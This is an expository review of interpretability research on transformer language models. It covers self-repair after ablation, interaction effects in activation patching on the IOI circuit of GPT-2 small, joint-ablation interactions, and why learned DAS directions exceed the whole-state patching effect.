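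Standard ablations fix $v$, or draw it at random, without regard to $m$ and $\Delta$. In an invented example, a core neuron has an average activation of 1 over the whole dataset. On pair 1 its activation is 3 for the true statement and −1 for the false one. On pair 2 it is 3 and 2. The doses for the true statements are:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Dose on pair 1 | Dose on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
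| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Mean | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Resample, first donor | 3 | +1 | +1 |
| Resample, second donor | −1 | −1 | −7 |

Zero ablation partly inverts the signal on pair 1 and pushes it far outside the natural range on pair 2. For the false statement of pair 1, it gives +0.5, which leaves some of the original signal. Mean ablation removes the signal exactly on pair 1 but not on pair 2, where the contrast is small. Resampling can leave the neuron unchanged or invert it, depending on the donor.

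The same problem appears in real data. The dose from mean ablation averaged about 0 but reached 5.1 in magnitude on some pairs. On IOI, mean ablation fell outside the natural range on 40% of sentence pairs for name mover 9.6 and 8% for name mover 9.9. Two prompts can therefore show very different amounts of self-repair even if the later components follow the same rule on both.

### Measuring counterweights and relays

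To find that rule, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another. They measured single output directions, such as an MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head, each of which always writes along the same vector. For a given dose and direction, the procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a statement with the core set to the chosen dose, and record the score.
2. Run the partner statement with the core the same distance from the midpoint on the other side, and record the direction's activation.
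3. Run the first statement again with the core still at the chosen dose, but give the direction the activation from step 2.

The direction's contribution, $E$, is the score in step 1 minus the score in step 3. It is positive if the direction supports the right verdict and negative if the direction opposes it. The core has the same dose in both runs of the first statement, so its effect cancels out. Earlier studies of self-repair measured only a component's direct effect on the logits, while this method also captures a direction's effects through later components.

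Within the natural range, the contributions lay close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The term $\text{own}$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core, and $\gamma$ is the direction's coupling to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative $\gamma$ a counterweight and one with a positive $\gamma$ a relay. In the toy case, component B is a counterweight with $\text{own} = 0$ and $\gamma = -gX$.

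One Mistral neuron has $\text{own} = -0.39$ and $\gamma = -0.40$. The line predicts that it contributes −0.79 in the intact model and about 0 at full inversion, and the measured averages were −0.76 and +0.04. About half of this neuron's opposition to the verdict therefore came from the core's signal, and the opposition disappeared when that signal was fully inverted.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a coupling reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The team fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. There, the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance (out-of-sample $R^2$), depending on the model.

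### Counterweights that change sign

A counterweight neuron can push the model toward the wrong verdict at one intervention strength and toward the correct one at another. The table gives the contributions of one Gemma neuron and one Qwen neuron, summed over the true and false statements.

| Dose to the core | Within the natural range | Gemma neuron | Qwen neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact model) | Yes | −2.1 | −5.7 |
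| −1 (full inversion) | Yes | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| −3 | No | +3.3 | +6.2 |
| −5 | No | +3.8 | +8.4 |
| −7 | No | +3.9 | +8.7 |

The reversal follows from the coupling. At a negative dose, the core pushes towards "false" on a true statement, so a neuron that opposes the core pushes towards "true", the correct answer. At full inversion, Gemma still judged both kinds of statement correctly, and this single neuron restored 17% of what the swap had removed on true statements and 25% on false ones.

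The Qwen neuron changes sign only outside the natural range, so its large positive values are weak evidence about normal operation. Both neurons also level off at extreme doses instead of continuing to rise in a straight line. Of the 68 coupled directions, only ten stayed on their lines beyond full inversion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore limit their claim about the law to doses between −1 and +1.

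If the law holds, ordinary ablation cannot produce this kind of reversal. It sets the core to a value that does not depend on whether the statement is true, so a counterweight has no inverted signal to oppose. Ablation can still strengthen a behavior by ending a counterweight's opposition, as in the toy case with $g = 1.3$.

Rescaling does not explain the sign changes either, because multiplying a contribution by a positive factor cannot change its sign. Ahmad and colleagues checked one neuron in each of three models and found that rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in that neuron's contribution. But they swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap does not necessarily shorten the residual stream. They accept that the 4.5% limit does not apply to ablations, so their result does not contradict Rushing and Nanda's.

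### Released opposition or a response to damage

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the only explanation for self-repair is that ablation releases opposition already present in the intact model. On this view, the term "repair" is misleading because no component takes on a new role in response to damage.

IOI is an important test because its backup name movers are the best-known example of components that seem to take over a job. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all as counterweights: negative name mover 10.7, name mover 10.0 and five backup name movers. Two other backups had no measurable coupling. The last head, negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response that became linear once the researchers also controlled head 10.7. Head 11.10 had been receiving much of the core's signal through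 10.7.

Head 10.7 had by far the strongest coupling, at −0.89, while the couplings of the other six heads add up to −0.36. By this count, roughly 70% of the compensation came from head 10.7 suppressing copying less, and 30% from the other heads copying more. These shares are imprecise because the effects of connected heads can overlap, but they suggest that much of the "backup" behavior in IOI is reduced copy suppression.

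"Opposition" describes the other 30% less well. A negative $\gamma$ means only that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and such a head can still support the right answer at every dose if its own term is large enough. The linear response is evidence against a mechanism that switches on at some level of damage, but it does not show that every counterweight lowers the score in the intact model.

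Two further results suggest that the couplings are part of the trained network and not products of the intervention. The four models showed the same compensation before instruction tuning. The size of $\gamma$ also correlated with how well a direction's input weights lined up with the core's output vector, an alignment that can be computed without running the model (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). However, this alignment predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted $\gamma$, so the correlation is not specific to the coupling.

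A gradual response is well supported for these directions, but not an exactly linear one, even though the straight line fits well. The two test doses lie between doses the team had already used, so any smooth curve would predict the results reasonably well. Interpolating between neighboring doses predicted them better than the line did, and so did a quadratic curve. The curvature was small, and including it barely changed the estimates of $\gamma$.

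The experiments also do not rule out true backups elsewhere. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component that had no coupling in the intact model and became active only after an ablation would be a real exception. They tested one true/false task at one answer position, plus IOI. For the true/false task, they selected directions whose output raises or lowers recognizable words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays among these directions may not hold for others. This selection would also have excluded any compensating component whose output has no clear meaning in words.

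A fixed set of couplings could explain some of the noise that led Rushing and Nanda to doubt a single mechanism, because resampling perturbs each token by a different amount. It does not obviously explain why they found different neurons compensating on different text, and a task whose prompts all have the same format cannot settle that question. Rescaling is also a separate cause whenever an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream. Released opposition probably accounts for much of the self-repair in the tasks that Ahmad and colleagues studied, but the evidence does not show that it is the only explanation.

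Rushing and Nanda proposed another explanation of backups in which the model also doesn't have to detect damage. Under their iterative inference hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream in a way that tends to improve the current answer. An early head that copies the name also adds a signal that the name has been copied. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal disappears and a later head copies the name instead.

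Some of their observations fit this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names on ordinary text without ablation, and they also start copying in IOI when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 Medium contributed less when the researchers added its own output back into its input. However, the researchers saw no sign of self-repair for induction heads and previous token heads, which may do work that later layers cannot easily repeat.

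Partial repair is usually tolerable for a researcher searching for a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component with a large effect tends to stay visible even when only 30% of the effect survives. But uneven repair can change which borderline components a search includes. Overcorrection is worse because it reverses the sign of the measured effect, so a component that supports the behavior appears to harm it. Ablating the component together with its suspected compensators, or weakening it in steps, can help show whether the sign comes from the component or from later ones.

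## Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Self-repair is one case of a wider pattern, in which a component's effect depends on what the other components are doing. A head that copies whichever name it attends to helps the model answer "Mary" if earlier heads have directed its attention to "Mary", and hurts if they have directed it to "John". Statisticians call this an interaction. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) cites a medical example, a study of a stomach infection in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones. An average over all ages could hide both effects.

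Activation patching can be done in two directions, testing a component while the rest of the model processes either the corrupted prompt or the clean one. The two results can differ in size and even in sign.

### One head, four runs

The head's output can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, and so can everything that bypasses the head, which is the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. This gives four runs, each with later layers recomputed. In the table, $Y$ is the logit difference in each run. Its first index refers to the rest of the model and its second to the head, with 1 meaning clean.

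| | Head corrupted | Head clean |
|---|---|---|
| Rest corrupted | $Y_{00}$ (the corrupted run) | $Y_{01}$ (head restored) |
| Rest clean | $Y_{10}$ (head corrupted) | $Y_{11}$ (the clean run) |

Restoring the head in the corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect (PIE), and corrupting it in the clean run gives the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction effect (INT) is the difference between them:

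$$\mathrm{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00} \qquad \mathrm{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}$$

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}$$

So NIE = PIE + INT. The pure direct effect (PDE), $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$, is the effect of changing everything except the head. The total effect, $Y_{11} - Y_{00}$, equals PIE + PDE + INT.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe PIE as the effect that flows only through the component, and NIE as that effect plus an interaction. The word "pure" in PIE can mislead, because PIE depends on context as much as NIE does. PIE is the component's effect when the rest of the model is in its corrupted state.

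The experiment covered all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. Each corrupted sentence used the same template with new names, none of them repeated. For name mover head 9.9, the average pure indirect effect (PIE) was +2.575 and the average interaction (INT) was −2.281, which sum to an average natural indirect effect (NIE) of +0.294.

Measured against the total effect, head 9.9 looks much more important when it is restored than when it is corrupted. The two sentences of a pair end in the same word, and only attention heads move information between positions, so giving every head its corrupted output reproduces the corrupted run's prediction. Doing this lowered the logit difference by 3.68, which is the total effect. If the corrupted run's logit difference is set to 0, the clean run's is 3.68. Restoring head 9.9 alone raises the corrupted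 run to 2.58, or 70% of the way, while corrupting it alone lowers the clean run only to 3.39, a loss of 8%.

Copy suppression probably accounts for part of the gap. In the clean sentence, negative name mover 10.7 counteracts head 9.9, and this effect weakens when 9.9 is corrupted. The corrupted sentence does not contain "Mary", so when a researcher restores 9.9 there, 10.7 has no earlier copy of the name to attend to.

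| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.361 | +0.002 | −0.359 |

Restoring name mover 9.6 raises the logit difference, but so does corrupting it in the clean run, by 0.473. The head ranks second of 144 by PIE and 142nd by NIE, so a researcher who used only NIE would conclude that it was one of the most harmful heads in the model.

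Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern. Both belong to the part of the circuit that responds to the repeated "John". Restoring either one has almost no effect in a corrupted run, where no name repeats and the rest of the circuit isn't using their information. In the clean run, though, they are the two most important heads by NIE.

For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, PIE also varies so much between sentence pairs that its standard deviation is larger than its average.

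### When the interaction vanishes

Four invented functions show how the later computation determines INT. In them, $h$ is the head's signal and $b$ is the signal that bypasses the head. Both are 0 in the corrupted run and 1 in the clean run.

| Later computation | Output | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the signals | $h + b$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs both (AND) | $hb$ | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Needs either one (OR) | $h + b - hb$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
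| Flips the head's effect | $h(2b - 1)$ | −1 | +1 | +2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda compare a head and its backup to an OR gate. They also describe the AND case, where corrupting either input breaks the output, and restoring one input has no effect while the other stays corrupted. In the last row, the head does the same thing in both contexts, but this supports the behavior in the clean context and harms it in the corrupted one.

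The general formula comes from moving between the four runs gradually. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything that bypasses it. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the logit difference as a function of the residual stream $z$, and $z'$ the stream in the corrupted run. Define

$$g(s,t) = \Psi(z' + s\,\delta_M + t\,\delta_B)$$

where $s$ moves the head from corrupted (0) to clean (1) and $t$ does the same for the rest. NIE is the change in $g$ along $s$ with $t = 1$, and PIE is the same change with $t = 0$. Their difference is therefore the integral of the mixed second derivative over the square:

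$$\mathrm{INT} = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s\,\partial t}\,ds\,dt = \delta_M^\top \bar H\,\delta_B$$

$\bar H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures curvature, meaning how much the effect of a small step in one direction changes after a step in another. The size of the interaction has an upper bound:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|$$

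INT is zero if changing the prompt leaves the head's output or the bypass unchanged, and small if the prompts barely differ. It is also zero, even if the head's output and the bypass both change a lot, when the later computation simply adds the effects of the two changes. In a transformer, the effects may not simply add because attention, the MLPs and normalization are nonlinear.

The measurements mostly fit this explanation. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved a head's patched activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also ranked GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE on several tasks and correlated the rankings. The correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt changes one word from singular to plural or back. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names and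 0.509 when it used unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it fell to 0.15. A rank correlation gives heads with almost no effect as much weight as important ones, so noise among unimportant heads may explain some of the disagreement, but it does not explain the opposite rankings of heads such as 9.6 and 8.6.

Circuit-finding methods are often tested on models built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, which means researchers know the true circuit in advance. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most operations combine changes additively. In 99 of 129 such programs, every INT was below 0.00001 in size. A method can therefore succeed on this benchmark without being tested on interactions as large as those in GPT-2.

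### Ablating every head costs less than ablating the circuit

The same arithmetic applies to groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues split the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the other 118, then replaced the outputs of either group or both with those from the corrupted sentence. The table shows how much the logit difference changed relative to the clean run.

| | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
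|---|---|---|
| Circuit intact | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | −4.75 | −3.68 |

Ablating all 144 heads does less damage than ablating only the 26 in the circuit, and this held on 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. Ablating the other heads lowers the score for the right answer by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated (1.07 using the rounded figures in the table).

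If the effects of the two separate ablations added up, the joint loss would be 4.75 + 1.44 = 6.19. The actual joint loss is about 2.5 smaller. This difference is the cross-interaction between the groups, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues write as xINT = −2.52.

Ablating the 26 heads overshoots by the definition used for patching. Ablating all 144 heads reproduces the corrupted run, so the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3.68 logits. Ablating the 26-head circuit removes 4.75 logits, or 129% of the gap. The recovery score is therefore (3.68 − 4.75)/3.68 = −0.29, where 0 would match the corrupted run. The model ends up favoring "John" by about one logit more than it does after a sentence that mentions neither name. One plausible reason is that the remaining heads still process the clean sentence, in which "John" appears twice, without the S-inhibition heads that normally turn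 attention away from that name.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, saw this pattern earlier when they cut connections instead of heads. On IOI, and on a task in which GPT-2 small completes a year that must be later than one in the prompt, cutting every connection in the model did less damage than cutting only the connections in the circuit. This happened when they replaced activations with values from a matched prompt but not when they replaced them with zeros. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit, because the amount of damage is sensitive to artefacts of the dataset.

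The two replacement methods give different results because only one can reproduce a normal response. Taking every activation from the matched prompt gives the model's ordinary response to that prompt. Taking only some of them mixes two prompts, and the result can score lower than either. Zeroing every activation doesn't reproduce the response to any prompt, so complete removal has no such advantage over partial removal.

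Shi and colleagues also removed connections from the IOI circuit one at a time, starting with the ones that seemed least important. They could remove about 20% of the connections with little loss. As they continued, a smaller circuit sometimes matched the full model better than a larger one, which they attribute to mechanisms such as the negative name movers.

### Heads that change sign after a second ablation

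To find out which heads depend on the name movers, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's NIE before and after ablating name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. A positive NIE means that the head supports the right answer.

| Head | Intact model | Name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Backup name mover 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.31 |
| Backup name mover 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.24 |
| Negative name mover 10.7 | −1.25 | +0.27 |

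Head 10.2 behaves as a backup should, contributing more after the name movers are ablated. The other two heads lower the right answer's score in the intact model but raise it after the ablation. Wang and colleagues had reported the same reversal for head 10.7.

Copy suppression could also explain why the effect of head 10.7 reverses. The head suppresses "Mary" while the name movers promote it. If the rest of the model leans towards "John" without the name movers, the head suppresses "John" instead, which helps the model answer "Mary".

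A head with an INT near zero can still depend strongly on particular other heads, because INT compares the head's effect in only two contexts, one where the whole rest of the model is clean and one where it is all corrupted. Head 11.2 has an INT of +0.002, but its effect changes by 0.60 when only the name movers are ablated.

A sizeable INT doesn't show which components a head interacts with either. Ablating the name movers changed the effects of backup heads 10.10 and 10.1 by less than 0.02, even though both have negative INT, which is consistent with overlap with the name movers. Backup head 9.0 also barely responded, but that is less surprising because it can't read the name movers' outputs. It is in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and in the layer before 10.0.

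The harm from the negative name movers also depends on other heads. Ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 changed head 10.7's NIE from −1.25 to −0.62 and head 11.10's from −0.83 to −0.41. This makes sense if S-inhibition leads the model to predict "Mary", since that is the prediction these heads suppress.

### What a joint ablation shows

For two components A and B, the cross-interaction is the joint loss minus the sum of the separate losses:

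$$\mathrm{xINT}(A,B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

The sign of xINT is easy to misread. If a behavior needs both components, ablating either one destroys it and ablating the other as well adds nothing. The joint loss is then smaller than the sum of the individual losses, so xINT is negative. If either component is enough, ablating one has no effect but ablating both destroys the behavior, so xINT is positive. These signs are the opposite of those for INT in the table of gates.

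Both negative and positive interactions occur in real circuits. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a duplicate token, induction or previous token head had negative cross-interactions, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use information from those earlier heads. The strongest was −0.503, between heads 8.6 and 5.5. In the later-year task, ablating MLP 1 reduced performance by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 reduced it by 0.517, but ablating both reduced it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that the two MLPs partly compensate for each other, so testing them one at a time understates their joint importance.

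*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) splits each interaction into synergy and redundancy. A component can take part in both kinds of relationship, and combining them in one signed number lets them cancel. Across 45 pairs of IOI heads, the strongest synergy is between an induction head and an S-inhibition head, at 0.383 with almost no redundancy. The strongest redundancy, 0.226, is between a duplicate token head and an induction head.

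Two other papers apply joint ablation outside IOI, and both interpret a joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects as redundancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studies sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating six important heads together had 0.17 to 0.24 times the summed effect of ablating them separately, and the paper concludes that the heads compensate for one another. But if they did, ablating each head separately should have a small effect and ablating all six a large one, which would put the ratio above 1. If the behavior needed all six heads, ablating any one would destroy it, and the ratio would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

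The choice of metric also makes the ratio ambiguous. The paper reports the effects of single heads as KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If it measures joint effects the same way, two heads that change the logits identically would have a ratio of 2, and two that change them in exactly opposite ways would have a ratio of 0, even if the heads don't interact. A low ratio therefore shows that the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, but it doesn't identify the reason.

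*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) compares joint and separate ablations of attention heads and selected MLP neurons in medical language models. In AlphaMed-8B, the joint effect was 1.806 (about 24%) smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The paper calls this redundancy as well, but the evidence is a single unreplicated measurement. It does not interpret the smaller interactions in its other models.

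### Two words that restore more than the whole input

Interactions can also make a partial patch stronger than the complete one. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested seven models on pairs of movie reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb, which made one review positive and the other negative. They copied the complete residual stream at those two words from one run into the other. In Pythia-410m, this restored 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15, with confidence intervals starting at 104% or higher. In the other six models, the most the patch restored was between 98.3% and 100.0%.

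Copying every position of a layer must restore exactly 100%, because all later computation depends on those states alone. Adding the remaining positions to the two-word patch therefore has to lower the effect. With the total effect set to 1, the decomposition for layer 15 is

$$\underbrace{1.217}_{\mathrm{PIE}} + \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{PDE} + \mathrm{INT} = -0.217$$

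For layer 14, the remaining terms sum to −0.203. Attention in the many layers before these can copy information from the adjective and the verb to later words, so the other positions also carry information about the sentiment.

PDE and INT could add up to −0.217 in different ways. If INT is zero, the other positions push the answer back by 0.217 on their own, as the negative name movers do. If PDE is zero, the other positions have no effect on their own but weaken the effect of the two words. Copying every position except those of the two words would measure PDE directly and show which case is closer to the truth.

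This overshoot comes from the network's response to a state that mixes two reviews. The patch was not trained, so it could not have learned to produce large effects, as distributed alignment search (DAS) can.

### Whether to remove the interaction or report it

A researcher who wants a single number for each component can shrink INT by choosing more similar prompts, as the curvature bound implies. But when the corrupted IOI sentence only swaps the two names, a name still repeats, so the heads that detect repetition differ less between the two prompts. Ranking by NIE then places all four induction heads outside the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second when the corrupted names are unrelated.

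Ranking by PIE also removes INT, but PIE and NIE each miss a different part of the mechanism. The circuit contains nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads. With unrelated names, NIE places all nine in the top 26, while PIE places only head 5.5 there, in 19th place. However, NIE demotes name mover 9.9 from first to 12th. It also demotes the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, from between 4th and 12th to between 15th and 128th.

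Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend treating INT as a finding. Reporting it seems right, because dependence on context is part of how the model works, and a score that leaves it out describes the model less accurately. Reporting it also takes little extra compute, since PIE and NIE each need one patched run per component in addition to the clean and corrupted runs. A large gap between PIE and NIE is a reason to test the component in more contexts before calling it helpful or harmful.

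INT is harder to interpret than to measure. Its values made sense in IOI because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads does. Where many components share a function, a head's INT combines its relationships with all of them and may have no clear meaning. INT also depends on the choice of prompts, so anyone reporting it has to specify how they built the corrupted prompts.

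### Too many combinations to test

A complete account would need the cross-interaction of every possible group. For a set $C$ of components, the joint loss is

$$\text{loss}(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \mathrm{NIE}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\ |T| \ge 2} \mathrm{xINT}(T)$$

The second sum has a term for each subset $T$ of two or more components. A researcher could test all 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. But the 26 circuit heads form about 67 million subsets, and all 144 heads form about $2 \times 10^{43}$, which would take more than $10^{29}$ years to test at a million subsets per second.

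Testing components one at a time can misidentify which ones a task needs. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives an example with three components. One performs the task, another always adds 1 to the output, and the third always subtracts 1. Removing either of the last two drops the score from 1 to 0, but removing both leaves it at 1. A search that discards one component at a time would keep both because each looks essential, although the task needs neither.

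There may be no efficient way to search for circuits in general. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the circuit search problem are NP-hard or harder for multilayer perceptrons, so no known algorithm solves every case in a practical amount of time. They also showed that many of these problems are hard to approximate well. These are worst-case results, and a particular trained model could still have structure that makes the search easier.

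Researchers therefore test only some subsets. Wang and colleagues used random subsets, groups of heads with the same role, and subsets built one head at a time to find the largest discrepancy between the circuit and the model. They found the backup heads by grouping heads by role, but this method requires guessing the roles beforehand, and researchers who guess wrong can miss an interaction.

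## Learned parts that move the output more than the whole

The two-word patch that overshot in Pythia-410m copied whole states. Other methods learn which part of a state to copy, often a single direction in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions. Copying that direction alone often changes the output more than copying the whole state, even though the whole state contains it.

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several ways of finding such directions in Pythia models on grammar tasks, scoring each method by how strongly its patches changed the model's answer. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains the direction, scored highest. The benchmark also scores a patch that copies the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published DAS scores by the whole-state patch's scores and found a median ratio between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size.

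Tanyel and Ayvaz argue that the excess in such results comes largely from the training objective, which rewards a patch for having a larger effect. They favor this explanation over the possibility that training isolates a concept, such as grammatical number, from everything else in the state that would interfere with it.

### How DAS learns a direction

Copying single neurons can miss a concept that is spread across several neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DAS to solve this problem and illustrates it with a tiny network that computes "P and Q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network's first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons mixes P with Q. The network adds the two neurons, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is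 positive.

If P is false and Q is true, the neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94. When both inputs are true, the first neuron's value is 0.60. If the first neuron stands for P, copying 0.60 into the run where P is false should change the answer to "true", but the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still "false". Rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees separates P from Q. Copying only the P coordinate then gives 0.08, which is "true".

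In a language model nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so DAS learns it:

1. Run the model on two inputs. The base run will receive the patch, and the source run supplies it.
2. Rotate the activations from both runs with the same matrix.
3. Replace one or more coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and let the base run continue.
5. Adjust the matrix by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the desired answer, and repeat.

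*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), which also studies how interventions can activate hidden pathways, describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis. The simplest version learns one direction $d$ of length 1. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations, the patch is

$$h_b \;\to\; h_b + (d^\top \Delta)\,d, \qquad \Delta = h_s - h_b$$

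*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) uses this version with the usual cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the patched model gives the source input's answer. The loss keeps falling until $p$ reaches 1, so if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.6 on the source input itself, a patch that produces 0.9 has a lower loss than one that reproduces the 0.6.

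### A reference without training

Tanyel and Ayvaz compare every trained patch with whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching transfers everything the network computed there on the source input, and it has no parameters that could be trained to produce a larger effect. Researchers also use controls such as arbitrary labels or untrained networks, but these adjust the comparison for a whole task or network and don't show what the trained network produces at one site.

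The measure is the logit difference, counting the source input's answer as the right one. The readout is the residual stream at the last position after the last layer. Whole-state patching there reproduces the source run's output, so its effect equals the total effect. At most sites inside the network, other positions still carry the base input. Whole-state patching at those sites can have almost no effect or, as in Pythia-410m, an effect larger than the total effect, so researchers have to measure the effect at each site.

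### How the rest of the state pulls back

The explanation uses a first-order approximation, which treats the output as changing in proportion to the state. Let $w$ be the gradient of the output measure halfway between the base and source states. It gives the change in the output per unit of movement in each coordinate. Copying the direction $d$ moves the state by $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$, so its effect is

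$$e(d) = (w^\top d)(d^\top \Delta)$$

For a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $w^\top\Delta$, the effect of copying the whole state. The effect of one direction therefore exceeds that of the whole state exactly when the effects of the others have a negative sum.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example in which the change between the inputs is $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and the gradient is $w = (1, 1)$, at 45 degrees to $\Delta$.

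| What the patch copies | Movement of the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction of the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between the change and the gradient | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| The direction at right angles to the halfway one | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The halfway direction's extra effect comes from moving the state 0.354 along the second coordinate, which the input does not change. The direction at right angles has a negative effect only because it undoes that movement. Nothing in the network opposes the behavior as the negative name movers do. The direction that captures the change perfectly, (1, 0), has an effect of exactly 1, so a larger effect does not mean that a direction captures the change better.

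The numbers 1.207 and −0.207 are the eigenvalues of the matrix

$$M = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w\Delta^\top + \Delta w^\top\right) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

With many input pairs, $M$ is the average of this matrix over the pairs, and the mean effect of a direction is $d^\top M d$, known as a Rayleigh quotient. It can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $M$, which Tanyel and Ayvaz call the Rayleigh range. The eigenvalues sum to the effect of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked these first-order results in the proof assistant Lean.

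### How far one direction can go

When every pair contrasts the same two answers, one angle predicts the largest possible effect at the readout. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the average change of the state and the gradient. If the change has length 1, whole-state patching moves the state by $\cos\theta$ along the gradient. Patching the halfway direction moves it by $\cos^2(\theta/2)$, which equals $(1+\cos\theta)/2$. The ratio of the two is

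$$\frac{\text{largest effect}}{\text{total effect}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1 when the change and the gradient point the same way, 1.207 at 45 degrees and 1.5 at 60 degrees. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees, which has a cosine of about 0.179, so the best single direction has about 3.3 times the total effect. The middle half of the angles ran from 73.1 to 83.2 degrees, which corresponds to ratios of about 2.2 to 4.7.

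Most of the change in the state at the readout therefore doesn't affect the choice between the two answers. A trained direction can use that part of the change to push the state further along the gradient than the source input does. Except in one model with capped logits, the angle predicted the largest effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% depending on the model.

### The objective selects the effect

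The network fixes the range of effects a learned direction can have, and the training objective determines where in that range the direction ends up. Some objectives keep rewarding larger effects, so they select a direction near the top of the range. Cross-entropy does this until the answer's probability approaches 1. Other objectives are lowest at a chosen effect, such as the total effect. Other methods don't use the effect at all, such as taking the difference between the average states of two classes.

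Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the readout of fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 model-task combinations. Each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. They then trained from the same initial directions to minimize the squared difference between the patch's effect and the total effect on each pair. The resulting effects differed from the total effect by a median of 3.0%. Only the loss had changed, so this is strong evidence that the loss causes the excess at the readout.

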